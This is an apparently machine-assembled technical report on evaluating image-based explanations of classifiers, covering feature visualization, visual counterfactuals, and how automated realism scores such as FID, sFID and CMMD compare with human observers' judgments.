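# Human evaluation of generated explanations, and what automated realism scores miss

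## Generated explanations, realism and the artifacts that matter

A generated explanation is a synthetic or altered image that shows what an image-recognition model, or some part of it, responds to. Such models are neural networks, which pass a photograph's pixel values through many layers of simple computing elements and produce a score for each possible label. The network learns the numbers that govern this process during training, so an engineer who wants to know why it labelled a scan "diseased" will not find the reason in the code. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to recover that reason, and one branch of the field uses images as explanations.

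The pictures come in two kinds. A *feature visualization* is an image optimized to excite one chosen unit of the network, where a unit may be a neuron, a channel of neurons or a learned direction in the network's internal activity. A *visual counterfactual* is a minimally altered version of an existing image that changes a classifier's answer to a chosen alternative. A procedure generates both kinds, so anyone who relies on one has to work out how much of it comes from the model and how much from the procedure.

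### How the pictures come about

Feature visualization traditionally works by gradient ascent. The procedure starts from an image of, say, random noise and measures the response $a(x)$ of the chosen unit to that image $x$. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction of change in the pixels that would raise the response fastest, and takes a small step of size $\eta$ that way:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x a(x)$$

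After many repetitions the image excites the unit strongly, but it may be unrecognizable. Researchers therefore usually constrain it by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, blurring the image, or making part of its frequency content match that of a typical photograph. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead changes the objective, searching for an image whose activations inside the network follow the same distribution as those of real reference photographs, such as the ones that excite the unit most.

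Görgün and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the label "zebra", they picked the three most relevant channels in the last hidden layer, and the images for those channels showed stripes and fur texture. For "pineapple", the images showed groups of fruit, which they read as a sign of overfitting because many of the training photographs show such groups.

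For the other kind, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, use a portrait that a classifier labels "blond". Two small changes turn the label to "non-blond": darker hair, or a beard. The beard is the more interesting answer. It has no bearing on hair colour, so the classifier has presumably absorbed a coincidence in its training photographs. They write the standard search for such an image as

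$$\arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \; d(x,\tilde{x}) \quad \text{s.t.} \quad f(\tilde{x})<0 \;\wedge\; \tilde{x}\in\mathcal{M}$$

The solution $\tilde{x}$ is the image closest to the original $x$, measured by the distance $d$, that both belongs to the set $\mathcal{M}$ of natural-looking images and flips the label by pushing the classifier's score $f$ below zero.

Nobody can write down $\mathcal{M}$, so methods use a generator in its place. A generator is a model that produces images, often a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. A typical method adds noise to the portrait, runs the diffusion model to clean it up, and computes the gradient, which shows how to change the result to lower the classifier's score. It passes the gradient back through the denoising steps, which suppress much of what would not belong in a photograph, and repeats the process.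 Some methods also copy the original pixels back into selected regions to keep the edit small.

### Three properties that come apart

*Realism* is how hard it is to tell an image from a real one of the same kind. *Meaningfulness* is whether a viewer can correctly identify the feature or change the image should convey. *Faithfulness* is whether the image shows what the model actually uses. An image can have any one of these without the other two, but they are easy to confuse because we want an explanation to have all three.

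In the blond portrait example, suppose the method returns a flawless photograph in which the curtain behind the sitter is slightly warmer in color, but the label flipped because of a pixel pattern too faint to see. The image is realistic but has no other merit, because the curtain is the only change a viewer could point to and it plays no part in the decision. Now suppose the method draws a crude beard, and the label flips because of the hard black lines, which would have had the same effect anywhere in the frame. Nobody would mistake this image for a photograph, and although everyone would recognize the beard, as the method intended, beards have nothing to do with the flip.

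Images that are faithful but hard to understand are more familiar from feature visualization, where a tangle of texture can contain just what activates a unit and still mean nothing to a person. Görgün and colleagues report something similar in comparing their images with those of an older method, DeepInversion. One network, DenseNet121, gave the intended label to every DeepInversion image, but CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, gave it to only 10% of them. The perfect score is weak evidence of faithfulness, because DeepInversion optimizes the score for that label directly. For their own images, the figures were 99.9% with DenseNet121 and 59% with CLIP. These images are not photorealistic either, but Görgün and colleagues liken some of them to paintings by Manet and argue that people can understand what a painting depicts.

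Bender and colleagues argue that a low-quality counterfactual is worth more than a high-quality one if only the first clearly and correctly reveals the features a classifier uses. They have in mind "Clever Hans" classifiers, which reach right answers by relying on something irrelevant, such as the background. An explanation has to expose that flaw, even if the image looks odd. Realism still matters to them, because their notion of fidelity requires that the change from original to counterfactual be plausible in practice. That seems right, since a classifier's response to images unlike any it will receive is a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

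### Four kinds of artifact

An artifact is content that comes from the method of generation and not from the thing being explained. It matters when it changes what a viewer concludes about the model. Many artifacts are harmless. For example, a viewer who sees a zebra in broad brushstrokes will not conclude that the network responds to oil paint.

Viewers often cannot tell from an image alone whether something in it is an artifact. Photographs of birds tend to contain grass, so grass can appear in a visualization of a unit that responds only to beaks, and Görgün and colleagues warn that this misleads interpretation. The same grass would be a correct finding if the unit did respond to grass.

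The following division into four kinds is a working one made for this report, not taken from the literature. The estimates of what a score would detect or a viewer would notice are also the report's own, inferred from how the scores are computed and how the images are generated. The score is mainly the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones in the feature space of a fixed network. A lower FID is better.

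Some defects are local and easy to see, such as a motif that repeats across the whole frame or the blue and yellow tint that dominates a DeepInversion image of a dog. A viewer should catch nearly all of these. A realism score should catch them when they affect most of the set, but may miss them when they affect a few images or a small area. The results from Görgün and colleagues fit this only in part. On ResNet50, two methods that produce highly repetitive patterns had FIDs of 361 and 422, far worse than DeepInversion at 36 and VITAL at 59. But CLIP recognized only 30% of DeepInversion's images, compared with 67% of VITAL's, even though DeepInversion had the better FID. The same reversal appeared on DenseNet121, where DeepInversion and VITAL had FIDs of 0.20 and 0.27 and recognition rates of 10% and 59%. These FIDs used features from a ResNet50 instead of the usual Inception network, and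 DeepInversion and VITAL both explicitly match feature statistics of real images, which accounts for part of their good scores. CLIP's recognition rates may also differ from those of people.

A defect can mislead viewers even when they all see it. The pineapple units apparently did respond to groups of fruit. But if the method had repeated every motif, viewers could not have told whether the repetition came from what the unit responds to or from the method itself.

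At the other extreme, some changes are too small to see but still flip the classifier. Researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example. Bender and colleagues explain that counterfactual methods produce them because a classifier's score has many small, accidental dips. A search for the smallest change that crosses the boundary tends to find one of these dips, even if a generator keeps every candidate natural-looking. The flip then reveals little about how the classifier behaves more broadly. They propose training a second, smoother copy of the classifier and following its gradient, and add that most existing methods have no mechanism against the problem. FID does not detect it and, if anything, rewards the result, because the image is almost identical to a real photograph. A viewer who must decide whether the image is real will also accept it. Only a viewer who sees both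 versions and has to name the difference might catch the problem, by being unable to name one.

Plausible content added by the generator is even harder to detect. A generator trained on whole photographs may complete whatever it starts. When used to excite a beak unit, it could well return an entire bird on a branch against the sky. Nothing in the picture looks wrong, so it gets a high realism score, and a viewer has no reason to doubt that the branch belongs to the explanation. Görgün and colleagues say the key drawback of generators in feature visualization is that it is unclear which parts of the picture one can attribute to the network under study.

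Edits can also be incomplete. For example, a counterfactual for a medical scan with a lesion should show the same organ as healthy, but it might flip the classifier's label while leaving a faint outline of the lesion. The outline would very likely have little effect on FID, since it covers few pixels and the rest of the scan is intact. A lay viewer would probably miss it too. A specialist who knows what the healthy tissue should look like might notice it and conclude that the classifier accepts a faint lesion as normal.

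That conclusion could be true. The standard search looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the method of Bender and colleagues checks the classifier after each step and stops as soon as the label flips. A leftover trace can therefore mark where the classifier's boundary lies, or it can mean that the generator failed to produce healthy tissue, and one image is not enough to tell which. In a related case, a face already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", Bender and colleagues prefer one clear change to the mouth over a faint mix of changes to unrelated pixels with the same effect.

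### Where the literature places realism, and how rarely anyone asks a viewer

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 361 papers from twelve computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and proposed twelve properties of a good explanation. One of these, Composition, concerns an explanation's format and organization. The only automated test they found for it was "perceptual realism". They write that for images this can be measured with FID, which "has been shown to be consistent with human judgment", and they support that claim with the same citation they give for FID itself.

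Putting realism under presentation seems correct, because it keeps realism separate from Correctness, their word for faithfulness, and from Coherence, the agreement of an explanation with what people already believe. They illustrate the difference between Correctness and Coherence with a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow is correct because it shows what the classifier uses, even though it will look wrong to a viewer. The scheme has no separate property for meaningfulness. The closest thing is forward simulatability, a user test in which people see the explanation and guess the model's output.

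The trust in FID is harder to accept. Nauta and colleagues themselves repeat a warning from earlier work that computed proxies for human judgment are best used after human studies have confirmed that the type of model is interpretable. That confirmation is mostly missing for counterfactuals. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), participants rated counterfactual explanations for three datasets on several dimensions of quality. Their ratings generally correlated weakly with the standard metrics, and the correlations depended strongly on the dataset.

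*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent count of how often explainability researchers run user studies. It covers 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study, while 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. The 11% is approximate because a language model read the papers, and the researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked by hand.

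Other counts differ a good deal, mostly because they count different things.

| Count | Papers or methods covered | Share tested on people |
|---|---|---|
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers, three conferences, 2023–2024 | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers that introduce a method, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* | 18,254 papers from the Scopus database | 0.7% |
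| Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* | 100 counterfactual methods, all data types | 21% in the abstract, 25% in the text |

The 0.7% figure is surely too low. Suh and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and read only the 253 papers that matched, so they missed user studies that the abstract didn't mention or described in other words. They point out that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. The 22% and 11% figures come from different conferences and ways of counting, so they don't show a decline. None of these counts separates generated images from other explanations. The count by Keane and colleagues comes closest, and it found that only 7 of the 100 methods had been compared with another method in a user study.

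Cost explains part of this, but some researchers also object on principle. Nauta and colleagues report the argument that people favour simple explanations close to their expectations, and so penalize methods that reflect the network more accurately. The husky classifier shows that this worry is justified. The objection applies to asking people whether an explanation seems right, but much less to asking them what the image shows or whether it is a photograph, because those answers can be checked.

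Many existing human studies use weak tests. Suh and colleagues found papers in which participants were only asked whether they thought something was explainable, yes or no, or in which the new method was compared with an obviously bad alternative. Of the 128 papers with human studies, 13 did not report how many people took part. Comparing an explanation with no explanation is little better. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations raise user satisfaction whatever their quality or correctness.

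Adding more rating scales may not fix this. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues had 206 people rate 30 written counterfactual scenarios on eight scales, including feasibility, completeness, trust and overall satisfaction. Every pair of scales correlated except complexity and fairness, and the researchers suspect that people grade an explanation as a whole. If the same holds for images, viewers who find a counterfactual face convincing will tend to rate it as clear and trustworthy too, and separate scales for realism, meaningfulness and faithfulness would mostly measure one overall impression.

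## How automated realism scores are computed

Automated realism scores do not involve a human viewer. Most are versions of FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced to compare image generators. The calculation does not use the classifier or unit that the images are meant to explain.

### FID step by step

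The evaluator first passes every real and generated image through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The evaluator keeps the output of the last pooling layer rather than the predicted label. This output is a list of 2,048 numbers for each image, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains. Each number is a feature, which indicates roughly how strongly the image contains some pattern the network learned.

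For each set, the evaluator then computes the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the extent to which each pair of features rises and falls together. The score is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean vector and covariance matrix of the generated images, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ are the same for the real images. The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ stands for squared length, $\mathrm{Tr}$ for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $(C\,C_w)^{1/2}$ for the matrix that gives $C\,C_w$ when multiplied by itself. The first term grows when the average features differ, and the second grows when the features vary by different amounts or in different combinations. The formula gives the square of the Fréchet distance, which is the number people report.

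Each step loses information. Inception-v3 learned features that help separate ImageNet's labels, so a defect that doesn't affect those features doesn't affect the score. *MM2Latent* (2024) argues that these features, learned from animals and products, work less well for faces. This matters for counterfactual research, which tests many of its methods on faces. The pooling layer also averages each feature over an 8 × 8 grid of positions, so a defect that changes the response at one position changes the average by only a sixty-fourth as much.

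Reducing the features to a mean and covariance then discards the individual images, so the evaluator cannot tell from $m$ and $C$ which picture was odd, or whether any was. It also discards everything else about the distribution. Heusel and colleagues acknowledge that a full comparison would need many more statistics, and say they kept two "for practical reasons". They treat the features as Gaussian because, for a given mean and covariance, a Gaussian requires the fewest assumptions about the rest of the distribution. But suppose a feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in the real images, while in the generated ones it is always either +1 or −1, with equal probability. The means and variances match, so this feature adds nothing to the score.

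Heusel and colleagues checked FID by damaging images. The score rose steadily as they added noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls, and as they mixed ImageNet photographs into a set of celebrity faces. These checks are reasonable for a generator that produces uniformly poor pictures, but less informative for one that usually works and occasionally fails badly.

### How a severe defect gets diluted

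If the network had a single feature, with mean 0 and variance 1 across the real images, the formula would reduce to $(m-m_w)^2 + (s-s_w)^2$, where $s$ and $s_w$ are the standard deviations of the generated and real sets.

One method produces a severe defect in 5% of its images, which shifts the feature by 2, and leaves the other 95% perfect. The mean of its set is $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$ and the variance is $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 2^2 = 1.19$. The score is therefore

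$$0.1^2 + \left(\sqrt{1.19} - 1\right)^2 \approx 0.018$$

Another method shifts the feature slightly, by 0.5, in every image. The variance stays at 1, and the score is $0.5^2 = 0.25$, about fourteen times worse.

The average squared shift per image is nearly the same for the two methods, 0.20 and 0.25. The gap in their FID scores arises because FID averages over the images before squaring, so the good images dilute the effect of the bad ones. If the severe defect affected only 1% of the images, the score would drop to about 0.0008.

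The numbers are only illustrative, since a severe defect in a real image may shift hundreds of features at once. Still, the direction of the effect is wrong for explanations, because people read them one at a time, and someone who gets the defective picture isn't helped by the other nineteen.

### Sample size and resizing

Even two sets of real photographs would have a FID above zero, because means and covariances calculated from limited samples differ by chance. The formula cannot go below zero, so these differences push the score up. To continue the toy example, if all 2,048 features had variance 1, the first term for two sets of 1,000 real images each would be about 4 ($2{,}048 \times 2/1{,}000$). With 50,000 images each, the number Heusel and colleagues generated, the first term would be about 0.08. The second term adds more, since the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct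 entries to estimate.

Studies of explanations rarely have 50,000 images. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) generated counterfactuals from 50 photographs per starting class and calculated FID with 64 features instead of 2,048. The compromise is understandable, but it puts the scores on a different scale from the usual FID, and 50 images are still too few to estimate the covariance of 64 features reliably.

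Using the same number of images for every method makes their scores more comparable but doesn't fully correct for the bias. *TRIG* (2026) cites work by Chong and Forsyth showing that the size of the bias depends on the model under evaluation, so it can differ between two methods even when they use the same number of images.

Resizing can also easily affect the score. Inception-v3 takes images of a fixed size, so the evaluator usually has to resize them first, and different software does this differently. According to *MMoT* (2023), the choice of resizing method and compression has an especially large effect on the score. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu have published a library, Clean-FID, that standardizes these steps. If the real images are compressed files and the generated ones are not, part of the FID will come from the difference in file format.

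### Why counterfactuals score too well, and what sFID corrects

If the evaluator compares counterfactuals with the photographs they came from, each pair shares most of its pixels and has almost the same features, so the two sets of features have almost the same mean and covariance. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would get a perfect score of 0. Evaluators usually count only the counterfactuals that flip the classifier's label, which excludes unchanged photographs but not the adversarial examples described earlier.

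FID measured this way partly measures closeness to the originals. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, which introduced the DiVE method in 2021, uses FID to evaluate the "proximity" of counterfactuals. The effect also appears in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, where Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024) present a method that redraws one region of a photograph and copies the rest. When they started the redrawing from a noisy version of the original content instead of from nothing, FID against the originals fell sharply, which they attribute to the extra information available at the start. The pictures may also have become more realistic, but that FID couldn't distinguish greater realism from greater closeness to the originals.

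Jeanneret and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, proposed sFID, or split FID, as a correction. They divide the photographs into two parts, generate counterfactuals from one part, and compare them with the real photographs in the other. They repeat this ten times and take the mean:

$$\mathrm{sFID} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=1}^{10} \mathrm{FID}\left(\{\tilde{x} : x \in A_r\},\; B_r\right)$$

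where $A_r$ and $B_r$ are the two parts in the $r$-th split and $\tilde{x}$ is the counterfactual made from $x$. The idea had a forerunner in *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoder for Visual Counterfactuals* (2021), which compares 2,048 images with 2,048 others from the same test set. Later papers don't all follow the same recipe. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes a single split, with each half of the counterfactuals compared with the opposite half of the photographs and the two results averaged.

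The correction makes a large difference. Jeanneret and colleagues compared two versions of their own method, ACE, with an earlier diffusion-based method called DiME:

| Images and attribute | Method | FID | sFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ faces, smile | ACE ℓ1 | 3.21 | 20.2 |
| | DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 |
| CelebA-HQ faces, age | ACE ℓ2 | 16.4 | 28.2 |
| | DiME | 18.7 | 27.8 |
| BDD-OIA driving scenes | ACE ℓ1 | 2.09 | 22.13 |
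| | DiME | 13.70 | 26.06 |

ACE copies original pixels back outside the edited region, which improves its plain FID score. On driving scenes, DiME's FID is 6.6 times as high as ACE's, but its sFID is only 1.2 times as high. For age, DiME's sFID is lower than ACE's, although the difference of 0.4 is better read as a tie.

Before its final clean-up, ACE produces a rough image that can contain visible artifacts. In the ACE ablation study, the rough images for the age attribute on CelebA had a better FID than a version filtered through the diffusion model (3.93 against 4.23), but a worse sFID (6.71 against 6.20). For smiles, the rough images again had the better FID, and sFID was level.

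sFID doesn't solve everything, though. It stops the evaluator from comparing a photograph with its own copy, but the copied background is still a real background, and it looks as natural next to other people's photographs as next to the original. A small smear on an otherwise untouched face is nearly as diluted as before. Splitting the data also leaves fewer images on each side, so some of the rise from 3.21 to 20.2 is probably sample-size bias. An evaluator can find out how much by running the same split on unaltered photographs. If those got an sFID of 18, a score of 20.2 would be excellent, and if they got 5 it would not.

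FID also depends on which real images are used for comparison. When a method turns smiling faces into serious ones, the results should differ from the smiling originals, but FID computed against those originals penalizes the difference. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* by comparing counterfactuals with real images of the target class.

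### LPIPS

Papers on counterfactuals often print LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) next to FID, and a reader could easily take it for a second opinion on realism. It measures how far apart two particular images are. *AtteConDA* (2026) gives the formula, which for an original $x$ and a counterfactual $\tilde{x}$ is

$$d(x,\tilde{x}) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left(\hat{\phi}_l(x) - \hat{\phi}_l(\tilde{x})\right) \right\rVert_2^2$$

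The sum runs over layers $l$ of a pretrained network such as AlexNet. For each layer, $\hat{\phi}_l$ is the normalized activity, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width, and $w_l$ is the set of channel weights. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

LPIPS corrects a weakness of pixel-by-pixel distances, which correspond poorly to what people notice. Unlike FID, it also gives a value for every image pair. But it uses no real images other than the original. An ugly scratch on a cheek can easily have a lower LPIPS than a flawless change of hair colour, because the scratch alters less of the picture. Whether a higher LPIPS is better can vary even within one paper. Jeanneret and colleagues also use the distance between different counterfactuals to measure diversity, where higher is better. DiME scored 0.213 on that measure and ACE scored 0.110, a difference they attribute partly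 to DiME altering backgrounds that it should have left alone.

### A classifier that looks for fakes

A more direct approach is to train a classifier to tell real images from generated ones and measure its accuracy. Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021) did this alongside FID in *DISSECT*. Their generator is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which already learns against a discriminator, a second network trained to detect generated images. They still trained a new classifier afterwards, because a discriminator's accuracy can be misleading when the generator has been trained to fool it.

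An accuracy of 100% means that the classifier always identifies the generated image, and 50% means that it does no better than chance. On simple pictures of coloured shapes, its accuracy was 95–100% for images from several older methods, but 49.3% for those from DISSECT. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that DISSECT's images are indistinguishable from real ones.

The other columns of their results make this hard to accept. Precision and recall were both 0, which suggests that the classifier gave the same answer for nearly every image. The generated images may have had no detectable defects, or the classifier may have failed to learn to detect them. On synthetic images of skin lesions, it reached only 54.6% even against a baseline whose FID was 52.6, nearly twice DISSECT's 27.5. A weak classifier is therefore the likelier explanation, at least for that dataset. A simple check would be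 to add known defects to some real images and test whether the same classifier can learn to detect them.

With a good classifier, this test has a big advantage over FID because it gives a result for each image. Its overall accuracy can still be misleading. In the earlier case, 5% of the generated images had a severe defect and the rest were perfect. If the test used equal numbers of real and generated images, the best possible classifier would flag exactly the defective ones, and its accuracy would be only 52.5%. But its precision would be 100% and its recall 5%, which together show that a few images are certainly fake. Anyone who looked at the flagged images would see the defect at once.

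The opposite failure can occur when a strong classifier detects a trace of compression or a faint pixel pattern that no person could see. It might then reach 100% accuracy on pictures that would fool every viewer.

### Changing the network or the distance

Another group of scores keeps the comparison between sets but replaces Inception-v3. According to *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023), Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reported that patterns resembling ImageNet classes strongly influence FID, and they proposed using features from CLIP instead. Stein and colleagues proposed features from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. The choice of features can change how generators rank. In a comparison from *BRICS* (2023), the generator Projected GAN had the best standard FID of all the methods but the worst FID when it was computed with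 CLIP features.

This concern seems especially relevant to feature visualization, which is usually applied to networks trained on ImageNet. Inception-v3 probably learned many of the same patterns as these networks, so visualizations could get a good FID because they contain those patterns, not because they look natural.

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images and covers far more than ImageNet's labels do. But *M3-Score* (2026), which deals with radiology images, points out that CLIP learned from natural images and lacks the knowledge to judge fine anatomical and pathological structure. Switching from an ImageNet-trained network to CLIP therefore does little to improve tests of counterfactual scans, because neither network has learned what lesions look like.

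CMMD, proposed by Jayasumana and colleagues in 2024, changes both the network and the distance. It takes CLIP features and compares them with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The formula in *AtteConDA* comes down to

$$\mathrm{CMMD}^2 = S_{\text{real}} + S_{\text{gen}} - 2\,S_{\text{cross}}$$

Each $S$ is the average similarity between the CLIP features of two images, measured by a function that is higher for closer points. $S_{\text{real}}$ averages over all pairs of different real images, $S_{\text{gen}}$ over all pairs of different generated images, and $S_{\text{cross}}$ over all pairs with one image from each set. CMMD doesn't assume that the features are Gaussian, and its estimate has no sample-size bias, though it is still noisy for small samples. An older score, KID, uses the same type of distance but with Inception features.

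CMMD still has the full dilution problem, so *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) is too generous in claiming that it avoids the drawbacks of FID. If a share $p$ of the generated images is defective and the rest match the real distribution, the squared distance is $p^2$ times what a set of only defective images would get, or one four-hundredth when 5% are defective. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) points out that all these scores rest on a single global comparison, which overlooks the make-up of individual images.

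### R-FID

In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) altered every photograph in a set from ImageNet. Each alteration was too small to see but chosen to move the photograph's Inception features as far as possible. The FID between the altered and the original photographs was about 7,900. They also started from random noise and adjusted each image until its features matched those of a real photograph. The results still looked like noise, but their FID to ImageNet was 1.05.

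These are worst cases that someone has to construct. A counterfactual search does something similar, but it targets the classifier it is explaining rather than Inception, so an invisible change that flips the classifier may barely affect FID. The proposed remedy, R-FID, keeps the formula but replaces Inception with a robust version, trained so that its output changes little under small adversarial changes to the image.

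Zaher and colleagues report both FID and R-FID for counterfactuals of animal faces, and two older methods rank in a different order on each. REVISE has a better (lower) FID than VSGD, 18.5 to 23.5, but a worse R-FID, 50.1 to 46.7. Zaher and colleagues' own method does best on both, with an FID of 8.3 and an R-FID of 9.1. They interpret the older methods' poor R-FIDs as a sign that part of those methods' standard FIDs came from adversarial changes.

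That may well be right, but the sizes of the numbers can't show it. FID and R-FID use different features and have different scales, so a rise from 18.5 to 50.1 is not in itself a deterioration. Only the order of the methods can be compared across the two scores. The winning method also searches for counterfactuals in the feature space of a robust network. A different network was used for scoring, but both had the same kind of training, which probably gives the method an advantage. R-FID keeps FID's averaging and Gaussian assumption. Separate tests are needed to tell whether a flip reflects anything more than a fooled classifier.

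### What to report beside a score

An FID score of 12.4 is almost meaningless without at least the network, the layer and number of features, the software that resized the images, and the number of images in each set. For counterfactuals, the report should also specify whether the real set consists of the original images, other photographs or members of the target class, and give sFID with its splitting procedure.

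Researchers should also report which generated images went into a realism score. They usually keep only successful counterfactuals, so each method is scored on a different selection of images. In the ImageNet test by Jeanneret and colleagues, one version of ACE turned zebras into sorrel horses, or the reverse, in 47% of cases and the other in 81%. If FID covered only the successes, the first version was scored on fewer and perhaps easier images. Väth and colleagues recommend evaluating all the data, including failures. Reporting the score with and without the failures, along with the share of successful flips, would take almost no extra work.

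The most useful addition is probably a pair of reference values from the same pipeline. One is the score of real photographs against other real photographs, in equal numbers, which shows how low the score can go. The other is the score after the evaluator adds a known defect, of a kind that would matter for the explanation, to 5% of those photographs. If the second value is hardly higher than the first, the score can't detect that defect at that rate, and a good result doesn't show whether the defect is present. Repeating both measurements with different random selections would also show how large a difference between two methods has to be to be taken seriously.

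None of these measures shows what individual images look like, so a report should include some. A random sample is better than a hand-picked one. Images that a real-versus-generated classifier most confidently labels as generated are better still, because they are the most likely to contain a rare defect.

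## Where automated scores and human observers disagree

The weaknesses described so far follow from how the scores are calculated. To find out how much they matter, researchers show people the scored images. Nearly all of this work uses generated faces, bedrooms or scans that were not made to explain a classifier.

### One face generator and twenty observers

The closest look at FID and faces is *Beyond FID*, a short Eurographics paper by Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026). They trained a GAN on portrait photographs and saved it at 24 checkpoints, each with a lower FID than the last, from 20.84 down to 4.68. They left out higher FIDs because people in pilot studies consistently recognized those images as fake. They then generated 30 faces from each checkpoint and mixed these 720 images with 720 photographs.

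Twenty observers saw all 1,440 images once, in random order. In each trial, a cross appeared for 500 milliseconds, then a face for 350, and the observer pressed one key for "real" or another for "fake".

Observers' answers generally followed FID. In a logistic regression, each additional point of FID multiplied the odds of a "real" answer by about 0.73. Observers also took longer to call a face fake when it came from a good checkpoint, which Nierula and colleagues interpret as lower confidence. The time observers took to answer "real" hardly depended on FID.

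The researchers then looked at faces that observers had judged very differently from what the checkpoint's FID would suggest, and they describe three recurring patterns. Irregular skin texture made some faces from checkpoints with good FID scores look fake. Glasses made faces from these checkpoints look less realistic when badly drawn, but made faces from checkpoints with poor scores look more realistic when drawn well. Other faces had no obvious defect but still looked wrong, particularly around the eyes. Nierula and colleagues conclude that FID has "systematic blind spots for localized semantic artifacts".

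The experiment doesn't show that Inception-v3 is insensitive to glasses. FID is computed per checkpoint, so all 30 faces from one checkpoint share the same value. Some will look better than others, and every such difference counts as a disagreement between FID and the observers, even if FID measured average quality perfectly. If a good checkpoint occasionally renders glasses badly, its FID will stay low because few of its images have the defect. To test for this insensitivity, someone would have to compare Inception-v3's features for faces with good and bad glasses, or swap one kind for the other throughout a large set and recompute FID.

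Chance also plays a part. The realness of each face is the share of "real" answers among 20, which has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. The observers agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.301, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of the most surprising of the 720 faces will therefore be surprising by luck. Nierula and colleagues don't report how many of the faces had glasses, or whether glasses predicted the answers among faces from the same checkpoint, but this would be easy to check in their published data. The GAN may also be unusually bad at glasses. Its training photographs came from a collection cleaned to control for objects that cover the face, and if that removed many photographs of people with glasses, the GAN had few to learn from.

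The agreement between FID and observers also has limits. The regression treated photographs as images with an FID of 0, so the slope combines the difference between photographs and generated faces with the difference between good and bad checkpoints. The generated faces alone show the same downward trend, so its direction isn't in doubt. The bigger limitation is that all 24 checkpoints are the same network at successive stages of training. Faces look better as training goes on, and almost any sensible score improves too. Papers on explanations mostly use FID to rank different methods, which is harder.

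### Comparing different generators

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, collected 207,000 answers from over 1,000 paid participants, who saw one image at a time and decided whether it was real. The generated images came from 41 generators that other researchers had trained on four image collections. The study measured realism by the human error rate, the share of wrong answers, which is higher for more realistic generators.

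Diffusion models fooled people most often on CIFAR10 (very small pictures), ImageNet and LSUN Bedroom, even though GANs often had the better FID. On FFHQ (face photographs), GANs and diffusion models did equally well. But the face test included only one diffusion model, and Stein and colleagues could not reproduce its published FID of 4.98 (they got 8.11), so the result is weak evidence about diffusion models on faces in general.

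FID can disagree with people without being wrong, because people judge single images while FID also depends on variety. A generator that drew the same perfect dog every time would fool everyone but deserve a bad FID. Something similar happened with DiT, a diffusion model that the researchers ran with normal and with stronger guidance. Guidance pushes each image towards its label but reduces variety. People found the strongly guided images more realistic, but those images had a worse FID of 17.24, against 2.80 with normal guidance.

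Stein and colleagues argue that variety doesn't explain the general pattern. GigaGAN, for example, had a better FID than most of the diffusion models on ImageNet, although its within-class variety was further from that of real photographs. They also found that participants were not simply calling unusual photographs fake.

The researchers mainly blame Inception-v3, the network that supplies FID's features. They mapped which parts of an image most influenced FID, and found that these were typically not on the face in portraits and were on a single object in bedrooms. With DINOv2 features, the most influential parts usually covered the structure of the whole image. The researchers recommend computing the same distance with DINOv2 features, and say that this mostly fixes the disagreement with people.

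Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, report correlations between the human error rates from that experiment and several automated scores. Lower values are better for FID, its DINOv2 version, CMMD and SAS (the score the paper proposes), so a score that agrees with human observers should have a correlation close to −1.

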